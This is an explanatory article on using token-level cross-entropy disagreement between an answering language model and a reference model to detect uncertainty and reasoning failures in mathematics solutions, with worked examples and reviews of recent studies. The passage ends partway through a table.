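# Cross-entropy disagreement between two language models as a signal of uncertainty and reasoning failure

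## How two language models can be compared token by token

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Cross-entropy disagreement measures how much two models' probabilities differ at one place in the same text. Researchers have begun to use it to look for the points where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, computed it between a small model and a larger one at every step of mathematics solutions that the small model had written. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a closely related measure to predict which answers are wrong. Cross-entropy disagreement is appealing in practice because researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer.

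The answering model is the model that writes the solution, and the reference model is the one it is compared with. Papers use many other names for the pair, such as base and reasoning model, generator and verifier, or student and teacher. The reference model is usually the larger or better trained of the two, but the calculation doesn't require this.

### Writing text and scoring text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. At each position the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. After "2 + 2 =" most of the probability should fall on "4", while after "To solve this, we" it will be spread over many tokens.

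To generate text, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which occasionally produces nonsense. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show a greedy continuation of "The city of Paris is" that ends in "the capital of France", and a purely sampled one that ends in "accordion Tuesday gravel". Two settings keep such results rare. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a T below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Shen and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. Under those settings,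 a distribution of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) over three tokens becomes roughly (0.57, 0.39, 0.04), and the last token is dropped because the first two already add up to 0.96. Some randomness remains, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Generating text is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must run once per token. Scoring an existing text takes a single run, called a forward pass. This works because of causal masking, a restriction inside the network that, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it, makes the prediction at each position depend only on earlier tokens. The distribution at position 40 is therefore the one the model would have produced had the text stopped at position 39. The reference model takes the question and the finished answer as input and computes its distribution for every position in the answer, without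 generating any text.

Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, used the same property to generate text faster. A small model drafted a few tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla checked them. Scoring a short draft took Chinchilla about as long as sampling one token, but this holds only for short drafts. Gorbett and Jana scored worked arithmetic solutions of up to 256 tokens, which takes noticeably longer, but they still put the time well below what the larger model would need to write a solution itself.

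The reference model's distribution at position 40 depends on the 39 tokens that the answering model chose, including any mistakes. The distribution therefore describes how the reference model would continue this particular text, which may differ from how it would have solved the problem from the start.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

Write $p$ for the answering model's next-token distribution at some position and $q$ for the reference model's distribution at the same position, after the same text. The surprisal of a token $y$ under $p$ is

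$$h_p(y) = -\log p(y).$$

All logarithms here are natural, as in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), a paper on entropy and correct reasoning. A token with probability 0.98 has a surprisal of 0.02, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. The surprisals of an answer's tokens sum to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole answer.

Entropy is the average surprisal when the tokens come from the same distribution that scores them:

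$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

The entropy of a next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers often use it to measure a model's uncertainty. Its exponential is easier to interpret, as the effective number of options for the next token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly explains perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal along a text, as an average number of real choices for the next token.

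Cross-entropy takes the tokens from one distribution and the surprisals from the other:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y).$$

This is the cross-entropy disagreement of Shen and colleagues. It answers a definite question: if the answering model drew its next token many times over at this position, how surprising would those tokens be to the reference model on average? Subtracting the answering model's own entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

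$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how the measures behave.

| Answering model | Reference model | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
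| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.11 | 4.56 | 4.45 |

In the top row, both models are confident of the same token and every measure is low. In the middle row, both split most of their probability between two tokens, with an entropy equivalent to about 2.6 equally likely options. Cross-entropy rises to 0.94 even though the models agree perfectly, because it includes the answering model's own uncertainty as well as any disagreement between the two.

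The bottom row shows why a second model is used. The answering model is as confident as in the top row, so its entropy is again 0.11, and a monitor based only on entropy would not flag the position. Cross-entropy is about forty times higher, at 4.56. If the answering model's most probable token is wrong, the second model might therefore help catch a confident error that entropy misses. Gorbett and Jana call signals from within the answering model blind to such errors. But cross-entropy does not depend on which model is right. It would still be 4.56 if the answering model were correct and the reference model wrong, and it would be 0.11 if both were confident of the same wrong token.

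The order of the two models also matters. If the answering model assigns probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to three tokens and the reference model assigns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the KL divergence is 1.37, but swapping the models lowers it to 0.60. The first value is larger because the answering model often draws tokens to which the reference model gives almost no probability. Entropy over three tokens cannot exceed 1.10, but cross-entropy grows without bound as the reference model's probability for a token that the answering model might write approaches zero, so a few positions can dominate an average.

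The comparisons so far use whole distributions, which requires both models to have the same vocabulary. Shen and colleagues met this requirement by taking both models from one family, Qwen3. Another method ignores the answering model's distribution and records only the reference model's surprisal at the tokens in the answer. The reference model then needs only the text, so Gorbett and Jana could pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. However, the result depends partly on which tokens the answering model happens to draw. In the bottom row of the table, the written token will have a surprisal of 4.61 in 99 draws out of 100, but occasionally the answering model will draw the reference model's most likely token, and the recorded surprisal will be 0.02.

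Cross-entropy between two models was used to detect machine-written text before it was applied to reasoning. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) averaged it over a whole text, using two closely related models. They interpreted a high value in almost the opposite way, as a sign that the context would make any model's predictions look surprising, as after a request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. They divided by the value to cancel that effect. Only experiments can show whether a high value on a mathematics solution marks an error or just a point where many continuations are reasonable.

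### Ranking, and why a rank is not a probability

To test whether disagreement predicts failure, researchers combine the token scores of a solution into one failure score and check whether wrong solutions tend to score higher than right ones. They usually summarize the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of wrong solutions that score above it against the share of right solutions that do. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer.

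For example, if three solutions are right, with failure scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, and two are wrong, with scores of 1.2 and 3.0, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right solution. The wrong solution at 3.0 scores higher than all three right ones, and the one at 1.2 scores higher than two. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair, following the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). Perfect separation gives 1, random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that right solutions tend to have higher failure scores than wrong ones.

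The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.83 if all five are multiplied by ten or replaced by their exponentials. A score of 1.2 cannot be a probability, and rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 would not make them probabilities unless they were also calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a signal calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct about p of the time. For a failure score, this means that about 30% of the solutions given a 30% error risk should be wrong.

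The share of wrong answers in the pool also matters. In the example, a threshold of 1.0 flags three solutions, two of them wrong. If the same two wrong solutions were among thirty right ones, ten at each of the three original scores, the AUROC would stay the same. But the threshold would flag twelve solutions, two of them wrong, so the chance that a flagged solution is wrong would drop from 67% to 17%. Real test sets differ at least this much. The small model that Shen and colleagues studied, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, got 29.9% of its attempts right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 0.4% on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for high-school students.

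In experiments too, a method can do well on one of these properties and poorly on the other. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, turned running scores from partly written solutions into a probability that the final answer would be right. They measured the quality of these probabilities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On AIME 2025 problems, their simplest tracker improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a running average, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best standard baseline. AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works when few false alarms are allowed, because it averages over all thresholds. Hans and colleagues found that in their field it was often unrelated to the detection rate at false-positive rates below 1%.

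### Accuracy and Pass@8

Because sampling is random, a single attempt says little about what a model can do on a problem. Shen and colleagues therefore drew eight solutions per problem and reported two figures. Accuracy is the share of all attempts that are correct. Pass@8 is the share of problems on which at least one of the eight is correct. The general version, pass@k, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which estimates it for each problem from $n$ samples, $c$ of them correct, as

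$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With exactly eight samples and k = 8, this is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy and Pass@8 can differ widely. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an accuracy of 29.9% and a Pass@8 of 82%. If every attempt at every problem had the same 29.9% chance of success, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once on 94% of problems. The actual figure is lower because problems differ in difficulty, and extra attempts help little on those the model almost never solves. Pass@8 also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct solution among the eight, so it measures what a model is able to solve more than how far a user can rely on it. It is also noisy. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that a stable estimate needs many more samples than k, and on a set of 30 problems, the size of each AIME set, one lucky solution changes the result by 3.3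 points.

### Three questions

These tools can be used to test whether disagreement marks uncertainty, whether it marks mistakes, and whether its accumulation predicts a wrong final answer. Uncertainty is the easiest to test, by computing the answering model's entropy at the same positions and checking whether the two scores peak together. Testing for mistakes takes more work because someone has to identify the wrong steps in each solution. Testing whether disagreement predicts a wrong final answer requires only an answer key and a failure score for each solution, so AUROC figures are much easier to obtain than labelled steps. Predicting wrong answers successfully does not establish that disagreement marks mistakes. Song and colleagues make this distinction for their own method, claiming to estimate whether a solution will end in the right answer and leaving the task of finding the faulty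 step to future work with step-by-step labels.

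## What the disagreement score measures in theory

Rearranging the definition of the KL divergence shows that cross-entropy disagreement is the sum of two quantities, of which the reference model affects only one:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \quad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the answering model. The KL divergence is the extra surprisal from scoring the answering model's tokens with the reference model's probabilities instead of its own.

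### Total uncertainty and its two parts

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, use this sum to measure how uncertain a prediction is. They work with classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, and they compare the model that makes the prediction with the true model, meaning the one that generated the data. If $t$ is the true model's distribution, the total uncertainty is

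$$H(p,t) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t).$$

Schweighofer and colleagues interpret $H(p)$ as the uncertainty from predicting with the chosen model, and the KL divergence as the additional uncertainty from using that model instead of the true one. Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per token in the vocabulary, so the formula applies at any single position in a text. They tested it only on images and left text-generating models to future work.

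Schweighofer and colleagues call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Most researchers use "aleatoric" for chance in the world and "epistemic" for a lack of knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a Swedish lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks knowledge. The text "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and more training would not remove that uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues instead attach the aleatoric part to the model that makes the prediction.

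As a result, their aleatoric part can include uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance. Suppose a model gives Sweden, Finland and Norway probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 as the country where the lake Vänern is. Its entropy is 0.94, although the question has only one right answer. If the true distribution is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the KL divergence adds 1.37, for a total of 2.31. After "Vänern is", the same probabilities over three continuations might match the true distribution exactly. The entropy would still be 0.94, but the KL divergence would be zero. The KL divergence therefore distinguishes these cases when entropy alone cannot, but computing it requires knowing the true distribution.

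The true distribution is less clear for text. If it is the distribution that generated the training data, it includes wrong solutions as well as right ones, because the training text contains both. A language model that matched it perfectly would have a KL divergence of zero and would still make common mistakes.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes token entropy as local confidence about the next token, as opposed to uncertainty about the final answer. In its experiments on AIME 2024 problems, the entropy of two Qwen models fell in much the same way over correct and incorrect solutions. The KL divergence between two models also concerns only the next token, so it can be large where they prefer different but equally valid methods.

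### One reference model in place of the truth

Nobody can compute $H(p,t)$ for a real task, because $t$ is unknown. Schweighofer and colleagues list three ways to approximate it: replace $t$ with a single other model, replace it with the average prediction of many models that fit the training data, or compare the predicting model with each of those models and average the results. Cross-entropy disagreement between two language models is the single-model version, which they call "the simplest but probably biased choice". Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that even the average prediction does not in general equal the true distribution, and that there may be no plausible model that makes the same predictions as the average.

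The effect of the substitution is easy to write down:

$$H(p,q) = H(p,t) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{t(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The entropy term is the same on both sides, so all of the error is in the KL divergence. The last sum is positive when the reference model gives too little probability to the tokens that the answering model is likely to write, which produces false alarms. It is negative when the reference model gives those tokens too much probability, which causes the score to miss errors. Both kinds of error can be large. If the answering model is correctly confident with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the reference model has (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the sum is 4.45. If both models have (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) but the true probabilities are (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the sum is −4.45.

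Reading disagreement as total uncertainty therefore requires assumptions about the reference model. It should be closer to the truth than the answering model, at least for the tokens that the answering model tends to write. Its errors should also differ from the answering model's, because the score will be low when both models favour the same wrong token.

The models should also write in a similar style. Otherwise the KL divergence will be high wherever they would express the same step in different words. This is a concern for the pair that Shen and colleagues used, because Qwen3-0.6B-Base is a base model, while the 8-billion-parameter reference model was further trained to reason at length before answering. In one of their examples, the tokens that the reference model supplied include "Hmm" and "Wait", which may begin a useful check or may just reflect the larger model's style.

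In practice, the reference model may not need to be closer to the truth than the model being tested. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, had Qwen2.5-7B solve MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted the tokens in each solution where its distribution differed strongly from a reference model's. They used four reference models from the same family, with 1.5, 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and set a separate threshold for each. With each reference model, about 97–99% of the solutions without any such tokens were correct, compared with about 24–29% of those with eleven or more. The two smaller reference models worked about as well as the two larger ones, even though a 1.5-billion-parameter model approximates the correct distribution poorly. Perhaps models of any size diverge more on difficult passages, in which case disagreement could predict errors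 without measuring the distance to a correct distribution.

### An early test of a larger model as the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger language model as a proxy for the truth two years before the studies of mathematical reasoning. They justified this with scaling laws, the finding that larger models trained with more computation predict text better. Each pair of models came from a single family, such as the LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters. They ran both models on human-written text, mainly Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. The date mattered because a large model that had memorised an article would be confident for the wrong reason.

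The researchers selected tokens at which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely options. They then labelled each token by the large model's entropy at the same position. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they called the small model's uncertainty epistemic, since a better model could remove it. If the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they called the uncertainty approximately aleatoric. They excluded the cases in between from the main experiment.

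They then tested whether the small model's activations already contained this distinction. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from those activations without access to the large model.

| Small and large model | Probe AUROC | Best entropy threshold AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.59 |

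The entropy threshold did little better than chance, largely by design, because all the tokens came from a narrow band of entropy. The LLaMA probes, trained only on Wikipedia, still had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. When the researchers restored the intermediate cases and divided the tokens at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

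The small model's activations predict the large model's confidence across quite different kinds of text, so that confidence is unlikely to be arbitrary. But the experiment did not check whether the large model was right. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models also have epistemic uncertainty, which adds noise to the labels. If neither model has learned a fact, a token that depends on it ends up in the aleatoric group. The experiment also considers only tokens at which the small model is uncertain, so it excludes that model's confident errors, for which a second model seems most useful.

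### Why disagreement overlaps with entropy

Cross-entropy disagreement is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so it tends to be high wherever entropy is high. If the reference model were an exact copy of the answering model, the two scores would pick out the same tokens and the second model would add nothing. The scores still overlap when the models differ. For example, if KL divergence varied independently of entropy across positions, with the same variance, the correlation between cross-entropy and entropy would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

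Shen and colleagues found that the two scores largely pick out the same tokens, and they took this as evidence that disagreement marks difficult points rather than random mismatches. That evidence is weaker than it looks because cross-entropy is high when both models are uncertain, even if they agree. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated, so the reference model is probably uncertain at many of the positions where the answering model is.

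The KL divergence is a cleaner test of what the second model adds than cross-entropy is, because it leaves out the answering model's entropy. It may still peak where entropy does, but the formula does not force it to, so the overlap would be a finding about the two models. Shen and colleagues note that the KL divergence is closely related to their score and could replace it, but they used cross-entropy when they measured the overlap.

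However, a cleaner test does not necessarily detect errors better. Schweighofer and colleagues compared the measures on four image datasets, using sets of ten neural networks with the same design. They used one network to make the predictions and ranked these by uncertainty. They then averaged its accuracy over subsets ranging from the most certain half of the images to all of them. Ranking by entropy gave 87.50%, and ranking by the KL divergence from one other network gave 87.30%. Ranking by cross-entropy, the sum of the two, gave 87.96%, with a spread of about 0.1 points between runs. A second network can therefore add a little information even when, as here, it is no better trained than the first. Averaging the cross-entropy over many networks raised the figure to 88.24%.

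In the same study, entropy and the cross-entropy measures for a single predicting network ranked familiar images very similarly. On images from a dataset the networks had not been trained on, the correlations between measures were mostly very low. The built-in overlap between entropy and cross-entropy may therefore matter most on ordinary problems, where two models largely agree and the KL divergence is small.

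### The direction of the comparison

Like the KL divergence, cross-entropy changes when the two models swap places. The following table compares $H(p,q)$ with $H(q,p)$ for a confident distribution, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and a nearly even one, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33).

| Answering model | Reference model | $H(p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | $H(p,q)$ | $H(q,p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Nearly even | 0.11 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 3.05 |
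| Nearly even | Confident | 1.10 | 1.95 | 3.05 | 1.08 |
| Nearly even | Nearly even | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In the top row, the answering model is confident in one token, while the reference model divides its probability among three. The answering model nearly always writes the first token, which has a probability of about a third under the reference model, so $H(p,q)$ is only 1.08. In the other direction, about two thirds of the tokens drawn from the reference model have a probability of 1% under the answering model, so $H(q,p)$ is 3.05.

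In the table, $H(p,q)$, the direction that Shen and colleagues use, is much higher when the answering model is unsure and the reference model is confident than in the reverse case. This is another reason to expect overlap with entropy. $H(p,q)$ also barely distinguishes an answering model that may be overconfident (1.08) from two models that agree that several next tokens are plausible (1.10). The KL divergence does distinguish these cases, since it is 0.97 in the first and 0 in the second.

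Schweighofer and colleagues prefer $H(p,t)$ to $H(t,p)$ because it starts from the model that makes the prediction. $H(t,p)$ is the true model's entropy plus a term for the mismatch between the two models, but nobody can predict with the true model. However, $H(t,p)$ is also the answering model's average loss on tokens drawn from the true distribution, so it penalises overconfidence more directly. The choice depends on whether the aim is to check what the answering model is likely to write or to find likely tokens to which it assigns too little probability.

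Li and colleagues avoid the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies. It is the same in both directions and cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms. For the confident and nearly even distributions in the table, it is 0.27. Li and colleagues also tried both directions of the KL divergence, which worked but needed higher thresholds, and the best threshold varied more from model to model.

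### Whole distributions and written tokens

The reference model's surprisal at the token in the text, $-\log q(y)$, is a single-draw estimate of $H(p,q)$. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many draws, if the token is sampled from the answering model's full distribution. Researchers often don't sample this way. Suppose the answering model gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the reference model gives them (0.6, 0.39, 0.01). The cross-entropy is 1.09, of which the third token contributes 0.46. The sampling settings of Shen and colleagues exclude that token, and the average surprisal falls to 0.69. Greedy decoding always picks the first token, so the surprisal would always be 0.51.

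Even with full sampling, the surprisal of one written token is a noisy estimate of the cross-entropy at that position. The random errors largely cancel over a long answer, so written-token surprisal is better suited to scoring whole solutions than to locating a spike. Unlike the cross-entropy, though, it shows a slip caused by an unlucky draw at the position where the slip happens. If both models give three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and sampling picks the second, the surprisal is 4.61, while the cross-entropy stays at 0.11.

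Gorbett and Jana average the surprisal over the answer and take its exponential, which they call cross-model perplexity (CMP). From the same forward pass they also compute cross-model entropy (CME), the reference model's average entropy, $H(q)$, as it reads the answer. CME is close to the quantity that Ahdritz and colleagues used for their labels. It can be high even where the two models agree completely, so it does not measure disagreement. Gorbett and Jana suggest that CMP is most informative when the answering model is confidently wrong, and CME when a question depends on retrieving a fact. Cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence require the two models to share a vocabulary, but CMP and CME do not.

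### An objection to the two kinds of uncertainty

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple for what researchers want from it. The paper shows that researchers have used "aleatoric" to mean the randomness of the process that produces the data, the entropy a model would still have after unlimited training data, and the average entropy of many plausible models. These quantities can be equal in special cases but generally differ. The amount of uncertainty that more data would remove depends on which data people collect and how the model learns from them.

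This objection applies to any reading of $H(p)$ as the irreducible part of the uncertainty. In the lake example, a better-trained model would have much lower entropy at the same position. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ also does not show how much the answering model would improve with more training, because neither distribution contains information about how that model learns.

The arithmetic still holds, but with a more modest interpretation. Bickford Smith and colleagues evaluate a model against a reference distribution and split its expected loss into the spread of the reference data and the discrepancy between the model and the reference distribution. When the loss is surprisal, the spread is an entropy and the discrepancy is a KL divergence. The reference distribution can come from a human expert, a computer program or a sensor, and it may be imperfect. The formula gives $H(p,q)$ when the answering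 model $p$ supplies the data and the reference model $q$ predicts them. Cross-entropy disagreement is then the reference model's expected loss when it predicts what the answering model will write, and the KL divergence is the part of that loss that a perfect predictor of the answering model would avoid. This interpretation doesn't assume that either model is closer to the truth.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision being made and how bad each kind of error is. For example, if the loss is squared error, the measure is variance, and if the loss is surprisal, it is entropy. Someone deciding whether to accept a mathematical solution wants to avoid accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, which is a different loss from either. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect cross-entropy to find wrong steps better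 than the KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

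## Where disagreement appears along a solution

The meaning of a high disagreement score depends on which model's solution researchers choose to measure. If the weaker model wrote the solution, the stronger model would probably have continued differently at that point, perhaps because the solution is going wrong. If the stronger model wrote it, most of the steps are probably sound, and a high score marks a point where the weaker model might have departed from them.

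Shen and colleagues used solutions that the weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, wrote to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. The solutions were up to 16,384 tokens long. The reference model was Qwen3-8B.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of itself after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The stronger, trained versions wrote the solutions, so the weaker, untrained model is the reference here. The paper measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 0.69.

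### A few tokens carry most of the disagreement

Shen and colleagues summarize how unevenly disagreement is spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a solution has $N$ tokens with scores sorted from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(N)}$, the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2i-N-1)\,s_{(i)}}{N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{(i)}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if all tokens have the same score and close to 1 if a single token in a long text has all the disagreement. Shen and colleagues calculated it for each solution, averaged the results within each benchmark, and then averaged the six benchmarks to get 0.936. A solution would have the same coefficient if 6.4% of its tokens shared all the disagreement equally, but real scores fall off more gradually. On MATH-500, about 95% of tokens scored below 0.37, while 1% scored above 3.65, which is not far from the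 4.56 in the earlier example of two models confident of different tokens.

Any score of this kind should be somewhat concentrated, because much of a mathematics solution is nearly determined by the text before it. Two competent models will both confidently predict a closing bracket, for example, or a number copied from the question. Cross-entropy also includes the answering model's entropy, which is low at such tokens. Comparing the Gini coefficient of cross-entropy with that of entropy alone would show how much of the concentration comes from the second model.

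Solutions that never end may also raise the Gini coefficient. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the small model gives several wrong answers to a question about a soccer match and then repeats itself indefinitely. Both models can predict repeated text almost perfectly, so disagreement there should be close to zero, and a long run of near-zero scores raises the coefficient. If the first third of a text has a coefficient of 0.8 and the rest is a loop with no disagreement, the coefficient for the whole text is 0.93.

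Meng and colleagues also found that most tokens hardly differ, in text from much more capable models. They compared a model before and after training, using solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions with the training method SimpleRL, and at more than 83% with DAPO. DAPO sets a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, and it has no penalty for moving away from the original model. It also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 more, from 8% to 45%, compared with 26% for SimpleRL.

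These two models differ in more than one respect, so Meng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with DAPO, changing only the limit on upward updates. With the stricter limit, fewer positions had a noticeable divergence, but the largest divergences were larger. The share of positions where two models disagree therefore depends partly on training details that users may not know.

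The shares of positions with divergence close to zero also depend on how the researchers handled unlikely tokens. They used nucleus sampling with p = 0.7 and computed the divergence from the truncated distributions. Where both models give the same token a probability of at least 0.7, each truncated distribution contains only that token, so the divergence is exactly zero even if one probability was 0.72 and the other 0.98. This could have exaggerated the agreement, but the great majority of positions stayed close to zero when the researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions.

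Reinforcement learning may be a favourable case, since it adjusts what an existing model already does. Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B by supervised fine-tuning, teaching it to imitate solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. The resulting model differed from the original at many more positions, and by larger amounts, than after reinforcement learning. Two models with different training histories may therefore disagree throughout a solution, which would make a high score less distinctive.

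### Early peaks, and a smaller rise at the end

Shen and colleagues took the 1% of tokens with the highest disagreement in each solution and divided each token's position by the solution's length, so that 0 is the start and 1 is the end. These tokens are most common at about 0.05, and by about 0.2 they are roughly as common as they would be if spread evenly. They conclude that the models differ most over early choices, such as how to break the problem down, and much less over carrying out the plan.

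That is plausible, but the peak might come early for at least two other reasons. One is that the models differ in style. In the same soccer example, when the researchers let the reference model supply some of the tokens, the solution opens with "Okay, let's try to figure out", which is typical of a reasoning model but not of a base model. After a few sentences, the reference model's predictions can adjust to the style of the preceding text.

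The other reason is that solutions vary in length, so the same relative position can correspond to very different token counts. A position of 0.05 is the 20th token of a 400-token solution but about the 820th token of one that runs to the 16,384-token limit. If the small model finishes its attempt within 800 tokens and then repeats itself until the limit, the whole attempt falls in the first 5%. Measuring positions in tokens from the start, or cutting off the repetition, would separate this effect from a real concentration of disagreement in the planning stage.

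Meng and colleagues also found the highest average divergence near the start. Their reference model was the direct ancestor of the model that wrote the text. The average fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end. They attribute the early divergence to high-level choices about the solution, and the late rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop writing. A high score in the last few lines may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

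Individual solutions also vary a lot from the averages. Meng and colleagues found positions with high divergence scattered from beginning to end, so a monitor that checked only the opening of each solution would miss many of them.

### The overlap with entropy depends on the pair

Shen and colleagues compared the tokens where the two models disagreed most with the tokens where the answering model's entropy was highest. For each solution, they took the same percentage of tokens from the top of both rankings and measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has ten positions and eight are on both, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap was high at every percentage they tried, although part of it follows from the definition of cross-entropy.

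Meng and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike cross-entropy, is zero whenever two distributions are identical, however uncertain both models are. At positions with a divergence below 0.1, both models were mostly confident. At positions above 0.1, training with SimpleRL had mainly changed predictions about which the original model was uncertain, whereas training with DAPO had also changed many about which it was confident. In the comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, the looser limit on updates likewise produced more changes at positions where the original model had low entropy.

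The second model should therefore add more to an entropy monitor in the DAPO pair than in the SimpleRL pair. The evidence from Meng and colleagues is indirect, though, because they measured the weaker model's confidence on text the stronger model wrote.

At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was also the original model's most likely token about 30% of the time. It was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the original model. High divergence between the trained and original models therefore usually means they put different weights on the same few plausible continuations. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than a token to which one model gives almost no probability.

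### Planning words and the classifier behind them

Shen and colleagues report that disagreement spikes, here the top 1% of tokens in each solution, contain an unusual number of planning words. They identified planning words with a keyword list that includes words that mark steps ("first", "then", "finally"), logical connectives ("so", "because", "therefore"), verbs such as "let", "assume", "solve" and "check", and words that signal a change of course ("but", "wait", "instead"). A second group, which they call execution tokens, consists of numbers, operators, brackets, other formatting symbols and single-letter variables. They left out every token that matched neither group, including most ordinary words and punctuation.

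The percentages in the table are the planning words' share of the tokens that the classifier could place in one of the two groups.

| Benchmark | Whole solution | Disagreement spikes | Entropy spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.42% | 5.19% | 7.39% |
| MATH-500 | 2.22% | 15.98% | 15.90% |
| AMC 2023 | 1.63% | 16.37% | 17.94% |
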